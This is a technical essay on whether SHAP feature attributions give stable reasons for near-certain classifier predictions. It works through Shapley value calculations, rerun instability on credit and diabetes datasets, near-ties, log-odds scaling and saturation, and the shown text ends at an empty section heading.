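# Unstable explanations of near-certain predictions: do feature attributions identify the reasons for a decision?

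## What is being claimed when explanations are said to identify the reasons for a decision?

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks or patients into likely and unlikely diabetics. Developers train it on past cases, and the resulting model is often too complicated for anyone to see why it classified a particular case as it did. Explanation methods try to show why after the fact. One widespread kind gives each prediction a feature attribution, which is a list of scores, one per input feature (savings, age, length of the loan), that supposedly measure how much each feature contributed. The best-known family of such methods, SHAP, goes back to Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). People who review or contest decisions tend to treat the top few features on the list as the reasons.

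*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two explanations of the same decision disagree. A neural network trained on German Credit, a public dataset of about a thousand loan applicants, classes an applicant called Alice as a high risk, and the lender turns her down. When she asks why, the explanation method ranks her savings, employment history and credit duration highest. Later somebody reruns the same method on the same model and record, and the top three features are now the status of her checking account, her existing credit lines and her credit history. The two lists have no feature in common, although the refusal is unchanged. The October 2026 version of the paper instead uses record 187 of the same dataset. The model gives that applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, and a pair of runs again share none of their top three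 features. This case is extreme, and the explanation for the median record is far more stable.

The 0.94 is the model's prediction confidence, the probability it assigns to its output. Confidence differs from accuracy, which is how often the model is right; Alice might well have repaid despite the 0.94. It also differs from calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 94 of every 100 applicants who score 0.94 will be bad risks, but a poorly calibrated model can produce the same score. A two-class prediction counts as near-certain if its probability is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, the cut-offs that Hwang and colleagues use.

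### What the scores measure

SHAP scores are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players earn together. Each player's share depends on what he adds to the groups he could join. In model explanation, the features are the players and the prediction is the total being divided.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the method needs some way of computing what the model would output if it knew only some of the features. The usual device is background data, a sample of other people's records. To find the value of knowing only Alice's savings, the method keeps her savings, fills in everything else from the background records one after another, and averages the outputs. Write v(S) for the result when S is the set of known features. With no features known, v is simply the model's average output over the background data, and this average is the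 base value. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is a weight. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an equivalent recipe that makes sense of the weights: put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, note how much v changes when feature i comes in, and average over all the orders.

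With two features there are only two orders, so the calculation can be done by hand. An invented model estimates the probability that an applicant is a bad risk from whether she has missed payments and whether her savings are low. The probability is 0.10 for applicants with neither, 0.30 for those with low savings only, 0.50 for those with missed payments only, and 0.94 for those with both. The applicant whose prediction is being explained has both. The background data are four earlier applicants: two with neither, one with missed payments only, and one with low savings only.

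| Features known | Working | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.30) / 4 | 0.25 |
| missed payments | (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.94) / 4 | 0.61 |
| low savings | (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.94 + 0.30) / 4 | 0.46 |
| both | the applicant's own record | 0.94 |

Adding missed payments first raises v from 0.25 to 0.61, a step of 0.36. Adding them second raises it from 0.46 to 0.94, a step of 0.48. Their Shapley value is the average of the two steps, 0.42. For low savings the steps are 0.21 and 0.33, and the average is 0.27. The two Shapley values sum to 0.69, which equals the prediction minus the base value. So the attribution divides up the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group, and choosing a different group would change that difference.

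Why divide it this way? Lundberg and Lee answer with a uniqueness theorem. They ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, its score does not go down.

Lundberg and Lee claim that only Shapley values have all three properties, but their theorem also needs symmetry, which requires that two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score. They had called this property redundant. A bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample to the original claim and a full proof of the theorem with symmetry included.

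But the theorem takes v as given, and there is more than one way to define v. In the invented model, one could fill in the missing feature only from background applicants who share the known one. Knowing about the missed payments would then be worth 0.50 instead of 0.61, knowing about the savings 0.30 instead of 0.46, and the scores would be 0.445 and 0.245. These are conditional Shapley values, whereas the 0.42 and 0.27 are marginal ones. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two definitions agree only when the features are independent, which features of loan applicants seldom are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the conditional way but approximate it by assuming independence, which makes the computation manageable. The uniqueness result cannot determine which v to choose, but it still determines the scores once someone has chosen one, so Sundararajan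 and Najmi's claim that the variety of definitions makes the result meaningless seems too strong.

The claim must also specify which of the model's outputs is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a single model's probability, its log-odds (the same probability on another scale) and its yes-or-no decision. They found that the signs of the scores and even the most important feature could differ. This matters for Alice because she wants to understand a refusal, while SHAP, as lenders would normally run it, divides up a probability.

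In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that a procedure is meant to estimate, and an estimate is the result it returns on a given occasion. The estimand of a SHAP run is the set of Shapley values for one model, one input, one choice of output, one set of background data and one rule for filling in missing features. Together, these five things determine exactly one list of scores.

### Why two runs can differ all the same

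Computing the formula exactly takes many runs of the model. With 16 features, as in the German Credit experiments, there are 65,536 sets to evaluate, and each evaluation means running the model on every background record. Using all 790 training records would take some 52 million runs to explain one applicant. Practical methods therefore sample. Hwang and colleagues' main method, Kernel SHAP, evaluates 1,024 sets and, in most of their experiments, uses a sample of 100 background records. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the scores by fitting a weighted linear regression to the sets it has evaluated. For datasets with ten features or fewer, 1,024 evaluations are enough to cover every set, so the main remaining source of chance is the draw of background records. Some models need no sampling of sets. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features,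 each score is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average.

In the invented model, the draw of background applicants can change which feature ranks higher. Suppose a run uses only two of the four background applicants, one with neither mark and the one with missed payments. The same arithmetic now gives missed payments 0.26 and low savings 0.38, which reverses their order, although the prediction is still 0.94.

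The run's result is a poor estimate if the person who ran the method wanted to compare against all four background applicants. If they meant to compare against only the two in the sample, the estimand is different and the result is exact. Sarpong and Commey complain that studies often leave choices of this sort unstated.

### The argument from conflict

Cases like Alice's suggest a short argument:

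1. Two explanations that both identify the reasons for one decision cannot conflict.
2. Explanations of one decision do conflict, even when the model, the input and the method stay the same and the prediction is near-certain.
3. So some of these explanations fail to identify the reasons for the decision.

The argument is valid, but Alice cannot use it to determine which of her two lists is wrong, or whether both are.

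Two true accounts of the reasons for a decision cannot contradict each other, which can make Premise 1 look like a truism, but they can differ. Suppose Alice hears on Monday that her savings counted against her and on Tuesday that her checking account did. These may both be true, since a decision can rest on many things. But Alice was actually told something stronger: which three features had the largest scores in absolute size. Ties aside, two such top-3 sets with no feature in common cannot both be correct about the same sixteen scores.

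"The same sixteen scores" means the same estimand, and premise 2 can be challenged on this point. If each run's background sample defines its own comparison group, the runs estimate different quantities. A defender of SHAP could then say that the results don't conflict, just as two surveyors can report different heights for a hill if one measures from sea level and the other from the valley floor. But Alice can fairly reply that she asked one question. If the question changes with each run without her being told, the method has not identified the reasons she asked about, even if each answer is exact.

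Rerun variation, the change between runs of one method on one fixed model and input, is only part of the evidence that people cite for premise 2. Explanation instability is any change in the explanation while the decision stays the same. It includes method disagreement, where different explanation methods give different rankings for the same model and input. It can also come from model multiplicity, where several models are about equally accurate but work differently. For example, retraining the classifier may give Alice the same refusal with a new explanation. Premise 1 hardly applies to this example, because that premise is about one decision by one model, and two models may have different reasons for the same decision.

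Because the prediction is nearly certain, the instability of its explanations cannot be blamed on a borderline case. If the model had put Alice at 0.51, its defenders could have said that the considerations on either side nearly balanced, that a slightly different record would have changed the result, and that it is unsurprising if nobody can say what decided the matter. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found more variable explanations for low-confidence predictions, which encouraged the view that instability is mainly a problem of borderline cases. But Alice's 0.94 is nowhere near a cut-off that a lender is likely to use, and the model returns the same number every time. Its defenders can still argue, among other things, that a high output fixes the sum of the scores, given the base value, but not how that sum is divided among the features.

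### Three things the argument might show

The weakest conclusion is that a single run is unreliable. Anyone who treats one SHAP output as the explanation is relying on one random draw, and the next draw may rank other features highest. This conclusion still allows for a right answer around which the draws scatter. In the invented model, two background applicants can be picked from four in six ways. Two of the six picks reverse the order of the features, but the scores averaged over all six are exactly 0.42 and 0.27, the same as in the full calculation. Someone who accepts only this conclusion will ask for more samples, or for an exact computation where one is feasible, and then go on using attributions as before.

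A stronger conclusion is that attributions as a class do not identify the reasons, so Alice could not learn why the model classed her as it did even from exact scores, free of sampling noise. Variation between reruns cannot establish this by itself, because exact scores do not vary between runs. One would also have to argue either that the choice of v or of background data is arbitrary and the ranking depends on it, or that an average of marginal contributions is the wrong sort of thing to be a reason. Sarpong and Commey hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions, but this is not enough, because a measurement can depend on a convention and still be correct, as a height above sea level can.

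The strongest conclusion one could draw from unstable explanations is that there are no reasons to find. On this view, no fact about the model singles out some features as the reasons for Alice's refusal, so even a perfect explanation method would have nothing to report. Instability is weak evidence for this. If a bathroom scale reads 70 kilograms and then 75, its owner has grounds to distrust the scale, but not to conclude that he has no weight. To establish that there are no reasons, one would have to examine each candidate for what a reason could be in a model of this kind and show that none gives a definite answer. That depends on what an explanation should track, and there are several rival accounts of this.

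Hwang and colleagues have changed how they state their claim. In the abstract of January 2026, they wrote that multiplicity, their name for the phenomenon, "undermines expectations that explanations can reliably identify the reasons for an adverse outcome". This is the weakest conclusion if the stress falls on "reliably", but it leans towards the stronger claim about attributions as a class if it is read as a statement about explanations in general. In the abstract of the later version, they drop the claim about reasons and ask only that people read a SHAP run as one draw from a distribution. They had already described a SHAP explanation as one realization of a random variable in the January text. In the conclusion of the later version, they recommend computing several runs and reporting how they spread. This is sound advice for anyone who wants to know how much the scores vary, but more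 draws can only bring the estimate closer to its estimand, and they do not address whether that estimand is the reason for Alice's refusal.

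## How much do explanations of near-certain predictions vary?

How much explanations vary depends heavily on the dataset. When Hwang and colleagues explained the same predictions repeatedly, the top-ranked feature differed between two runs about 4% of the time on German Credit and about 43% of the time on Give Me Some Credit, both public datasets about borrowers. These rates cover predictions at every level of confidence. There is less evidence on near-certain predictions alone. Explanations usually vary less when the model is confident, but this pattern partly reverses on Give Me Some Credit.

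### How the experiments work

Besides the two sets of borrowers, the experiments use Diabetes, with 392 patients, and ACS Income, with 45,960 people surveyed in Virginia in 2018. Both have eight features. Hwang and colleagues trained five classes of model on each dataset, including two kinds of neural network. One is a multilayer perceptron, the standard simple design, and the other is FT-Transformer, which adapts the design used in language models to tables. They then used Kernel SHAP to explain each prediction for a held-out group of people five times.

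A computer's random draws start from a number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same draws. The experiments use separate seeds for training the model and for explaining it. Changing only the explanation seed leaves the model unchanged, so any difference between the explanations is rerun variation. Changing only the training seed measures the effect of retraining. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning did on German Credit and Diabetes, but less on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit. In the January text the researchers attributed this to dataset size, but in the later version they no longer claim to have shown that size is the cause. The figures below all come from reruns on a fixed model.

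Five runs give ten pairwise comparisons for each applicant, so the 198 German Credit applicants in the held-out group yield 1,980 comparisons.

### When is a difference large?

Hwang and colleagues compare two runs in three ways. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their scores. The top-3 Jaccard distance compares only which features are in each run's top three. To calculate it, they divide the number of features in both sets by the number in either, then subtract the result from one. The distance is 0 when the sets are the same, 0.5 when one feature has been replaced, 0.8 when two have, and 1 when all three have.

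These two measures can give very different results. Suppose one run gives five features the scores 0.060, 0.055, 0.050, 0.049 and 0.048, and the next run gives them the same scores in reverse order. The Euclidean distance is only 0.019, but the top-3 sets share just one feature, so the Jaccard distance is 0.8. Someone told only the three main reasons would think the explanation had changed almost completely, even though the scores show little change.

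Rank-biased overlap compares the whole rankings, with more weight on the top. If A(ℓ) is the share of features that the first ℓ places of both lists have in common, d is the number of features and p = 1 − 1/d, then

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(ℓ−1) A(ℓ) + p^d A(d)

where the sum runs over all depths ℓ from 1 to d. The researchers report 1 − RBO, so that a higher number means more disagreement. For German Credit's 16 features the last term carries about 36% of the weight, and it never registers any disagreement, because two complete lists always contain the same features. This makes the measure less sensitive to changes at the top than its description suggests.

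But how large does a distance have to be before it matters? The researchers build a reference level for each measure from simulated explanations. For the Euclidean distance, they take a fixed total of attribution, deal it out among the features at random, and do this twice. The expected squared distance between the two results X and Y is

E‖X − Y‖² = [2T² / (κ + 1)] × [1 − ρ²/k − (1 − ρ)²/(d − k)]

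where T is the total, k is 3, ρ is the average share that goes to the top three features, and κ controls how closely the random allocations keep to that average. The January text sets T at 0.4, the average in the data, and treats ρ = 0.7 and κ = 10 as central values. For German Credit this gives 0.0241, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.155.

For the two rank measures, the researchers assume that every run scrambles one central ranking. In this model, called a Mallows model, a ranking that has m pairs of features in the opposite order from the central one has probability proportional to q^m, where q is between 0 and 1. The reference level is the average distance between two rankings scrambled this way. The researchers chose values of q around the one that best matched the variation they had observed, so the reference level is partly fitted to the data it is used to assess.

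They then report exceedance, the percentage of comparisons with a distance above the reference level. This number is easy to misread. For top-3 sets on German Credit, the reference level is 0.298 and the smallest nonzero distance is 0.5, so a pair of runs exceeds the reference level if their sets differ by even one feature. A swap between third and fourth place therefore counts as much as replacing all three features.

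Exceedance is best read here as the rate at which the top-3 set changes. Exceeding the reference also does not mean that the lists are as good as random. There are 560 ways to choose three features out of 16, so two random choices would agree once in 560 times. The simulated rankings agree far more often. A changed set has a distance between 0.5 and 1, so their average distance of 0.298 means that between 30% and 60% of simulated pairs differ. The true share is near 60% because most changes replace only one feature. The FT-Transformer's explanations on German Credit exceed the reference in 25.9% of comparisons, averaged over four ways of choosing background records, which is less often than the simulated rankings differ from each other.

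### What changes between runs

The explanations look almost perfectly stable when measured by Euclidean distance. In runs with at least 100 background records, no more than 0.20% of comparisons exceeded the reference, for any dataset and either neural network. The rankings changed much more. The table gives results for the FT-Transformer with 100 randomly drawn background records.

| Dataset | People | All five runs do not agree on the top feature | Two runs disagree on the top feature |
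|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

On German Credit, about 16 of the 198 applicants would see their main reason change at least once in five runs. On Give Me Some Credit, about 6,100 of the 9,000 would. The instability there also affects the top of the short list, where the two leading features, ignoring their order, change in 52.6% of comparisons.

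Explanations also become less repeatable when the lender lists more features to make them fuller. On German Credit, the set of leading features changes in 14.3% of comparisons when it contains two features and in 45.7% when it contains five.

Many of these figures come from the FT-Transformer, and in the January experiments neural networks had more variable explanations than models built from decision trees. The 43% may therefore not apply to a lender with a tree-based model. But the problem could be worse with more features. On Arrhythmia, a medical dataset with 278 usable features, the researchers kept only ten non-zero scores in each explanation, and the top-3 set still changed in 78.3% to 83.9% of comparisons.

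### Larger and better-chosen background data

Drawing more background records reduces the variation on Give Me Some Credit, as expected if the variation came from drawing too few. The FT-Transformer's top-3 sets change in 49% of comparisons with 100 background records and in 19% with 1,600. The variation does not always fall smoothly, and on some datasets moderately increasing the number of records does not reduce it.

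With all 313 training records of Diabetes as background data, the rate rounds to zero, because the method covers every subset of the eight features and neither records nor subsets are sampled at random. On German Credit, even with all 790 training records, top-3 sets still change in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons for both neural networks under three of the four ways of choosing the background. With 16 features, the method still has to sample the subsets.

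These results favour the weakest of the three conclusions one might draw from unstable explanations, that a single run is unreliable. On Diabetes, exact scores exist for the comparison group used, and more computation removes the disagreement entirely. But someone must first choose the comparison group, and a stable result can still be wrong for the group they had in mind.

K-means backgrounds use the centres of groups of similar training records instead of randomly drawn people, and two runs produce very similar explanations. On Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that K-means explanations were in many cases further from those computed with the full training data than explanations from random samples were, even though they varied less among themselves. A lender who ran the K-means version five times and saw the same three features each time would not learn this from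 the reruns. CTE, a more sophisticated method designed to preserve the distribution of the full data in a small sample, did little better than random sampling at keeping reruns alike. It lowered disagreement about the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit but raised it slightly on the two smaller datasets.

Changing the definition of the value function does not eliminate the variation either. On Diabetes, the researchers estimated conditional Shapley values, which account for relations between features, five times for each patient. The FT-Transformer's top-3 sets were identical in 85.7% of comparisons, versus 73.8% for ordinary Kernel SHAP. For the multilayer perceptron, the figures were 82.2% and 80.1%. The two procedures also differ in how much they sample, so the improvement may not be due to the conditional definition.

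### Applicant 187 and the median applicant

Explanations can vary widely even for one person. The researchers ran Kernel SHAP five times, with 100 random background records, on record 187, the German Credit applicant with a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. Six different features appeared in the top three across the five runs.

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
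|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

No two runs produced the same top-3 set. The oddest result is for existing credits, which ranked second in one run but scored close to zero in at least three of the five, since its median equals its lowest score. All six ranges are above zero, so each of these features pushed the prediction in the same direction in every run, and only the size of the effect varied.

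The Euclidean distance would barely reflect this variation. Even if two runs had fallen at opposite ends of all six ranges, those features would have put them only 0.138 apart, below the reference distance of about 0.155.

Hwang and colleagues measure a record's stability by counting the features that reach the top three in at least four of the five runs. They call these features the stable core and describe the four-out-of-five rule as illustrative. Applicant 187 has no stable core, while the median German Credit applicant has three features in theirs. A reviewer who ran the explanation five times for the median applicant would see much the same three reasons nearly every time.

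A second summary compares each applicant's five rankings with simulated sets of five rankings. Only 0.2% of the simulated sets disagree as much as applicant 187's rankings. For the median applicant, 68% of the simulated sets disagree at least as much as the real rankings, so the typical explanation is more repeatable than most of the simulations.

If the simulation described German Credit exactly, and the applicants were independent of one another, a search of 198 applicants would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one case as extreme as applicant 187's. The instability of that applicant's explanation is real and would matter to them, but one case chosen as an illustration cannot show how common such instability is among people whose predictions are near-certain. That requires comparing confident and unconfident predictions as groups.

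### Confident and unconfident predictions

Hwang and colleagues make this comparison by keeping the model fixed and changing only the explanation seed. They call near-certain predictions "certain" and those with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 "uncertain". They leave out the predictions in between, which should make any difference between the groups easier to see.

They had the necessary probabilities for 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. In one of those, the multilayer perceptron on Diabetes, no prediction counted as certain, which leaves 18.

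In general, explanations of uncertain predictions varied more than those of near-certain ones. This supports the common view that instability is worst near the decision boundary, the line between the cases a model puts in one class and those it puts in the other. The exception was the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where, for several types of model, the rankings for near-certain predictions varied as much as those for uncertain ones, or more. Near-certain predictions on this dataset may have several features with nearly equal scores, which a small fluctuation can reorder, but the researchers have not established this.

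The paper presents the comparison only as a chart of distributions, so there are no published numbers for how often the top-3 set changes among near-certain predictions or how much the groups differ. This is a serious gap in the evidence because the argument from conflict depends heavily on near-certain cases.

The certain predictions also cover two kinds of people. A borrower with a 0.95 probability of being a bad risk will probably be refused and may well demand reasons, while one with a 0.05 probability will probably get the loan and never ask for any. If bad risks are rare in a dataset, most of its certain predictions will be for low-risk borrowers, and we can learn little about confident refusals from an average over the whole group. The researchers do not report results for the two kinds separately.

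The January text discusses this experiment under the title "Independence from Prediction Confidence", which overstates the result. If uncertain predictions generally have more variable explanations, stability does depend on confidence, at least on average. The experiment supports the weaker claim that a confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Applicant 187 is enough to prove that, and the Give Me Some Credit results suggest that such cases are not rare in some datasets.

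### Other evidence on confidence and stability

Earlier researchers had also found that explanations are better behaved where models are more certain, but they defined "better behaved" and "certain" differently. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues trained many models of the same type on different subsets of the same data. They called a case uncertain if the models' probabilities for it were unusually spread out, and measured how much its feature attributions varied from model to model.

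On Adult, an income-prediction dataset, the variance of exact Shapley values was more than five times as high for uncertain cases as for the rest. Exact values contain no sampling error, so this variation must come from differences between the models. But with SmoothGrad, which averages a neural network's sensitivity to its inputs over several noisy copies of the case, the variance was about the same in both groups.

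This is a different kind of certainty from the 0.94 in applicant 187's case. One model can give a probability of 0.94 while a retrained version gives 0.70, and Shaikhina and colleagues would count that disagreement as uncertainty. They would count a prediction as certain if all the models gave 0.51. Their main result is therefore about cases where models agree, and it neither confirms nor contradicts what happens when somebody reruns an explanation of one model.

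They also tested faithfulness by checking whether hiding features with higher scores changed the prediction more. On Adult, the average correlation was about zero for both certain and uncertain cases. Certainty made the attributions more consistent but not noticeably more faithful by this test, although a correlation so close to zero is also a reason to question the test.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, changed the input instead of the model. They moved a case slightly, recomputed its SHAP values, and looked for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the case. They compared this with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from classes that overlap in the data. If people with the same recorded savings and credit history sometimes repay and sometimes don't, collecting more such records will not remove it. (Epistemic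 uncertainty, by contrast, comes from having too little data of the relevant kind.)

Across ten datasets and three ways of estimating aleatoric uncertainty, 27 of the 30 correlations were positive, so explanations were usually more sensitive where the classes overlapped more. But most of the correlations were modest, ranging from −0.31 to 0.68 with a median of about 0.27, which is too weak to infer from a confident prediction that its explanation is robust. When Zhu and colleagues discarded the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, 29 of the 30 correlations were positive, and one on a wine dataset rose from −0.31 to 0.52. This suggests that a prediction can look unambiguous because the model has seen few similar cases, and that the explanation of such a prediction deserves less trust.

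*Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) is the closest precedent for the rerun experiments. It reports repeated runs of Kernel SHAP and LIME with the model and input fixed. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one case. The study did not measure prediction confidence, but it did look at a related quantity, how far a case was from the decision boundary.

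Across 1,000 cases, rerun variation in LIME's feature rankings fell into two clusters. Many cases had practically no variation, while others had a good deal. Most cases also had more stable explanations than the nearest point on the decision boundary did, which fits the usual finding that explanations are less stable there.

The gap between the nearest and second-nearest points on the boundary separated stable cases from unstable ones better than distance from the boundary did. Madaan and colleagues predicted that an explanation would be stable if the second-nearest point was at least 5% further away than the nearest. On average across two datasets and both explanation methods, 89.2% of the cases this rule picked out were stable, and the rule picked out 95.1% of all stable cases. In their account, explanations are unstable when two stretches of the boundary are about equally close, because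 different runs sample them in different proportions and the features that matter for crossing one may not matter for crossing the other. This can happen even when a case is far from the boundary.

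## Why does a near-certain output not fix the ranking of features?

A near-certain prediction constrains only the sum of its Shapley values, which must equal the prediction minus the base value. German Credit has sixteen features, so this gives one equation with sixteen unknowns. The ranking depends on how far apart the individual values are and how accurately the method estimates them, and a high probability doesn't guarantee that the values are far apart or that the estimates are accurate.

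### Near-ties

As an illustration not fitted to any study, suppose two features have exact scores of 0.050 and 0.045, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The estimated gap between the features then averages 0.005, with a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014. A run reverses their order when the estimated gap is negative, which happens about 36% of the time. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them reverses the order, which happens in 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 46%, of cases.

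This calculation does not use the model's confidence. If the gap and the errors stayed the same, the runs would disagree equally often whether the prediction was 0.51 or 0.99.

More sampling reduces the error in the scores, but slowly. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, point out that scores computed by averaging random draws have roughly normal errors that shrink with the square root of the number of draws. *Adalina* (2026) gives a matching bound for one version of Kernel SHAP, in which the number of model queries grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Cutting the error to a quarter therefore takes about sixteen times as many samples.

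| Sample size | Standard deviation of each error | One run reverses the order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.01 | 36% | 46% |
| 4× | 0.005 | 24% | 36% |
| 16× | 0.0025 | 8% | 14% |
| 64× | 0.00125 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Halving the gap between the two scores would quadruple the sample needed to reach each of these rates. If the scores were equal, either feature would be equally likely to rank higher in any run, however large the sample.

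Kernel SHAP estimates all its scores from the same evaluations, so their errors may be correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the first reversal rate only slightly, from 36% to 31%.

Applicant 187's scores look like a string of near-ties. Consecutive scores among the four highest medians differ by 0.004 to 0.008, while each of those features' scores varied by 0.037 to 0.070 over the five runs. Medians of five runs are rough, so the exact scores could be further apart. The evidence for near-ties on Give Me Some Credit is less direct. Hwang and colleagues found that several features there have small average scores, but they acknowledge that such averages do not measure the gaps within any one person's explanation.

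### How much there is to share

A confident prediction can be very close to the base value, in which case the feature scores must add up to a small total. In Give Me Some Credit, 6.7% of borrowers became seriously delinquent. Hwang and colleagues do not report their models' base values, but suppose that a model's average output is also 0.067. If the model gives a borrower a 0.02 probability of delinquency, the prediction is near-certain, and the scores of all ten features must add up to −0.047. For a borrower at 0.50, where the model is most uncertain, they must add up to 0.433, which is about nine times as large in magnitude.

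Because the average score is 0.067, at most 7.4% of borrowers can score 0.9 or higher, and at least a third must score 0.1 or lower. A near-certain prediction is therefore usually close to the average. If a model ignored its inputs and gave every borrower 0.067, all its predictions would count as near-certain, but all its Shapley values would be zero, so the features would have no ranking.

The −0.047 is a net total, so the individual scores can still be large. One feature could contribute +0.200 and another −0.247. Small scores are also not necessarily unstable. If every score and every error were a tenth as large, the features would change places just as often. A small total therefore makes the ranking less stable only if it brings the scores closer together without reducing the errors proportionally. This may happen on Give Me Some Credit, but Hwang and colleagues do not claim to have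 shown that the rarity of delinquency is the cause.

### Probability and log-odds

Many two-class models, including logistic regression, first combine the evidence on a scale called log-odds and then convert the result into a probability. If p is the probability, the log-odds are η = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the slope of the probability against them is

dp/dη = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a change in the evidence that would move a prediction of 0.5 by one percentage point moves a prediction of 0.99 by about 0.04 percentage points.

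It is tempting to conclude that high confidence squeezes the features into near-ties. For exact gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes, this is a mistake. By the chain rule,

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂η/∂xᵢ

and the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature of a given record, so it cannot change their order. Two log-odds gradients of 2.0 and 1.8 become probability gradients of 0.50 and 0.45 at p = 0.5, and 0.0198 and 0.0178 at p = 0.99. The first is 11% larger than the second in both cases.

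The factor does matter if the scores contain errors that do not shrink with it. For example, 0.0198 and 0.0178 both round to 0.02 at two decimal places. If each gradient had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the order would reverse in about one run in 5,000 at p = 0.5 but in 44% of runs at p = 0.99. If the errors arose in the log-odds instead, the factor would shrink them too, and the chance of a reversal would not depend on p.

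This argument applies only to two-class models. With three or more classes, the probability of one class also depends on the scores of the others, so the gradients of that probability can rank the features differently from the gradients of the class's score.

Even exact Shapley values can rank features differently on the two scales, because they compare whole predictions instead of slopes at a single point. In another invented model, credit history and savings each add to or subtract from the log-odds of being a bad risk. The applicant's credit history adds 2.0 and her savings add 2.1. The background data consist of two people whose savings add nothing. One person's credit history subtracts 3, and the other's adds 3.

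| Features known | v in log-odds | v in probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
| credit history | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| savings | 2.1 | 0.641 |
| both | 4.1 | 0.984 |

In log-odds, the applicant's savings have a slightly larger attribution than her credit history, 2.1 compared with 2.0. In probability, credit history has the larger attribution, 0.36 compared with 0.12, although the model, the applicant and the background data are the same and nothing has been sampled. If only her savings are known, her credit history could match either background person's, and the probability could be anything from 0.29 to 0.99. Once her credit history is known, the probability is already 0.88, so her savings cannot add much.

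Kumar and Chandran also explain such reversals by noting that, on the probability scale, a feature gets additional credit for removing uncertainty. They simulated a million cases in each of several settings, using two independent features. When the features moved the log-odds by only about 0.02 and 0.01, the same feature almost always ranked first on both scales, because the probability curve is nearly straight over so short a range. When the features moved the log-odds by about 2 and 1, the top feature differed between the scales in 3.5% to 5.5% of cases, and with very large movements it differed in about 7%. These rates may not carry over to models with ten or sixteen features, but *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, a 2021 paper, summarizes explanations for many cases and also shows features changing order between the two scales.

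### Saturation

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks all the gradients in the same proportion, so it preserves their ranking. Saturation, where a feature's effect reaches a ceiling, can change the ranking because it can shrink one gradient without affecting the others.

Suppose a model assigns someone with no missed payments a 0.09 probability of being a bad risk. Each of the first three missed payments adds 0.30, and further ones leave the probability at 0.99. For an applicant with five missed payments, one more or one fewer makes no difference, so the gradient for that feature is zero. Ranking features by gradient therefore puts any feature with even a slight gradient above missed payments, even though missed payments raised the probability from 0.09 to 0.99.

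Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, two attribution methods from 2017, are responses to this problem. Integrated gradients requires a reference input x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With no missed payments as the reference, the slope is 0.30 for the first three-fifths of the way and zero for the rest, so it averages 0.18. Multiplying by five payments gives 0.90, which equals the rise from 0.09 to 0.99. DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it works backwards through the network, passing on the differences in each unit's activity. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of it approaches integrated gradients when the input moves in small steps.

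Both methods still depend on the reference. If the reference were somebody with four missed payments, integrated gradients would again give missed payments a score of zero.

Repeated runs would not expose the problem with the plain gradient, because gradient methods return the same result every time for the same input (Gan, Ji and colleagues, *Is your explanation stable?*, 2022). A lender could rerun it a hundred times and get the same zero for missed payments.

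### What more computation can remove

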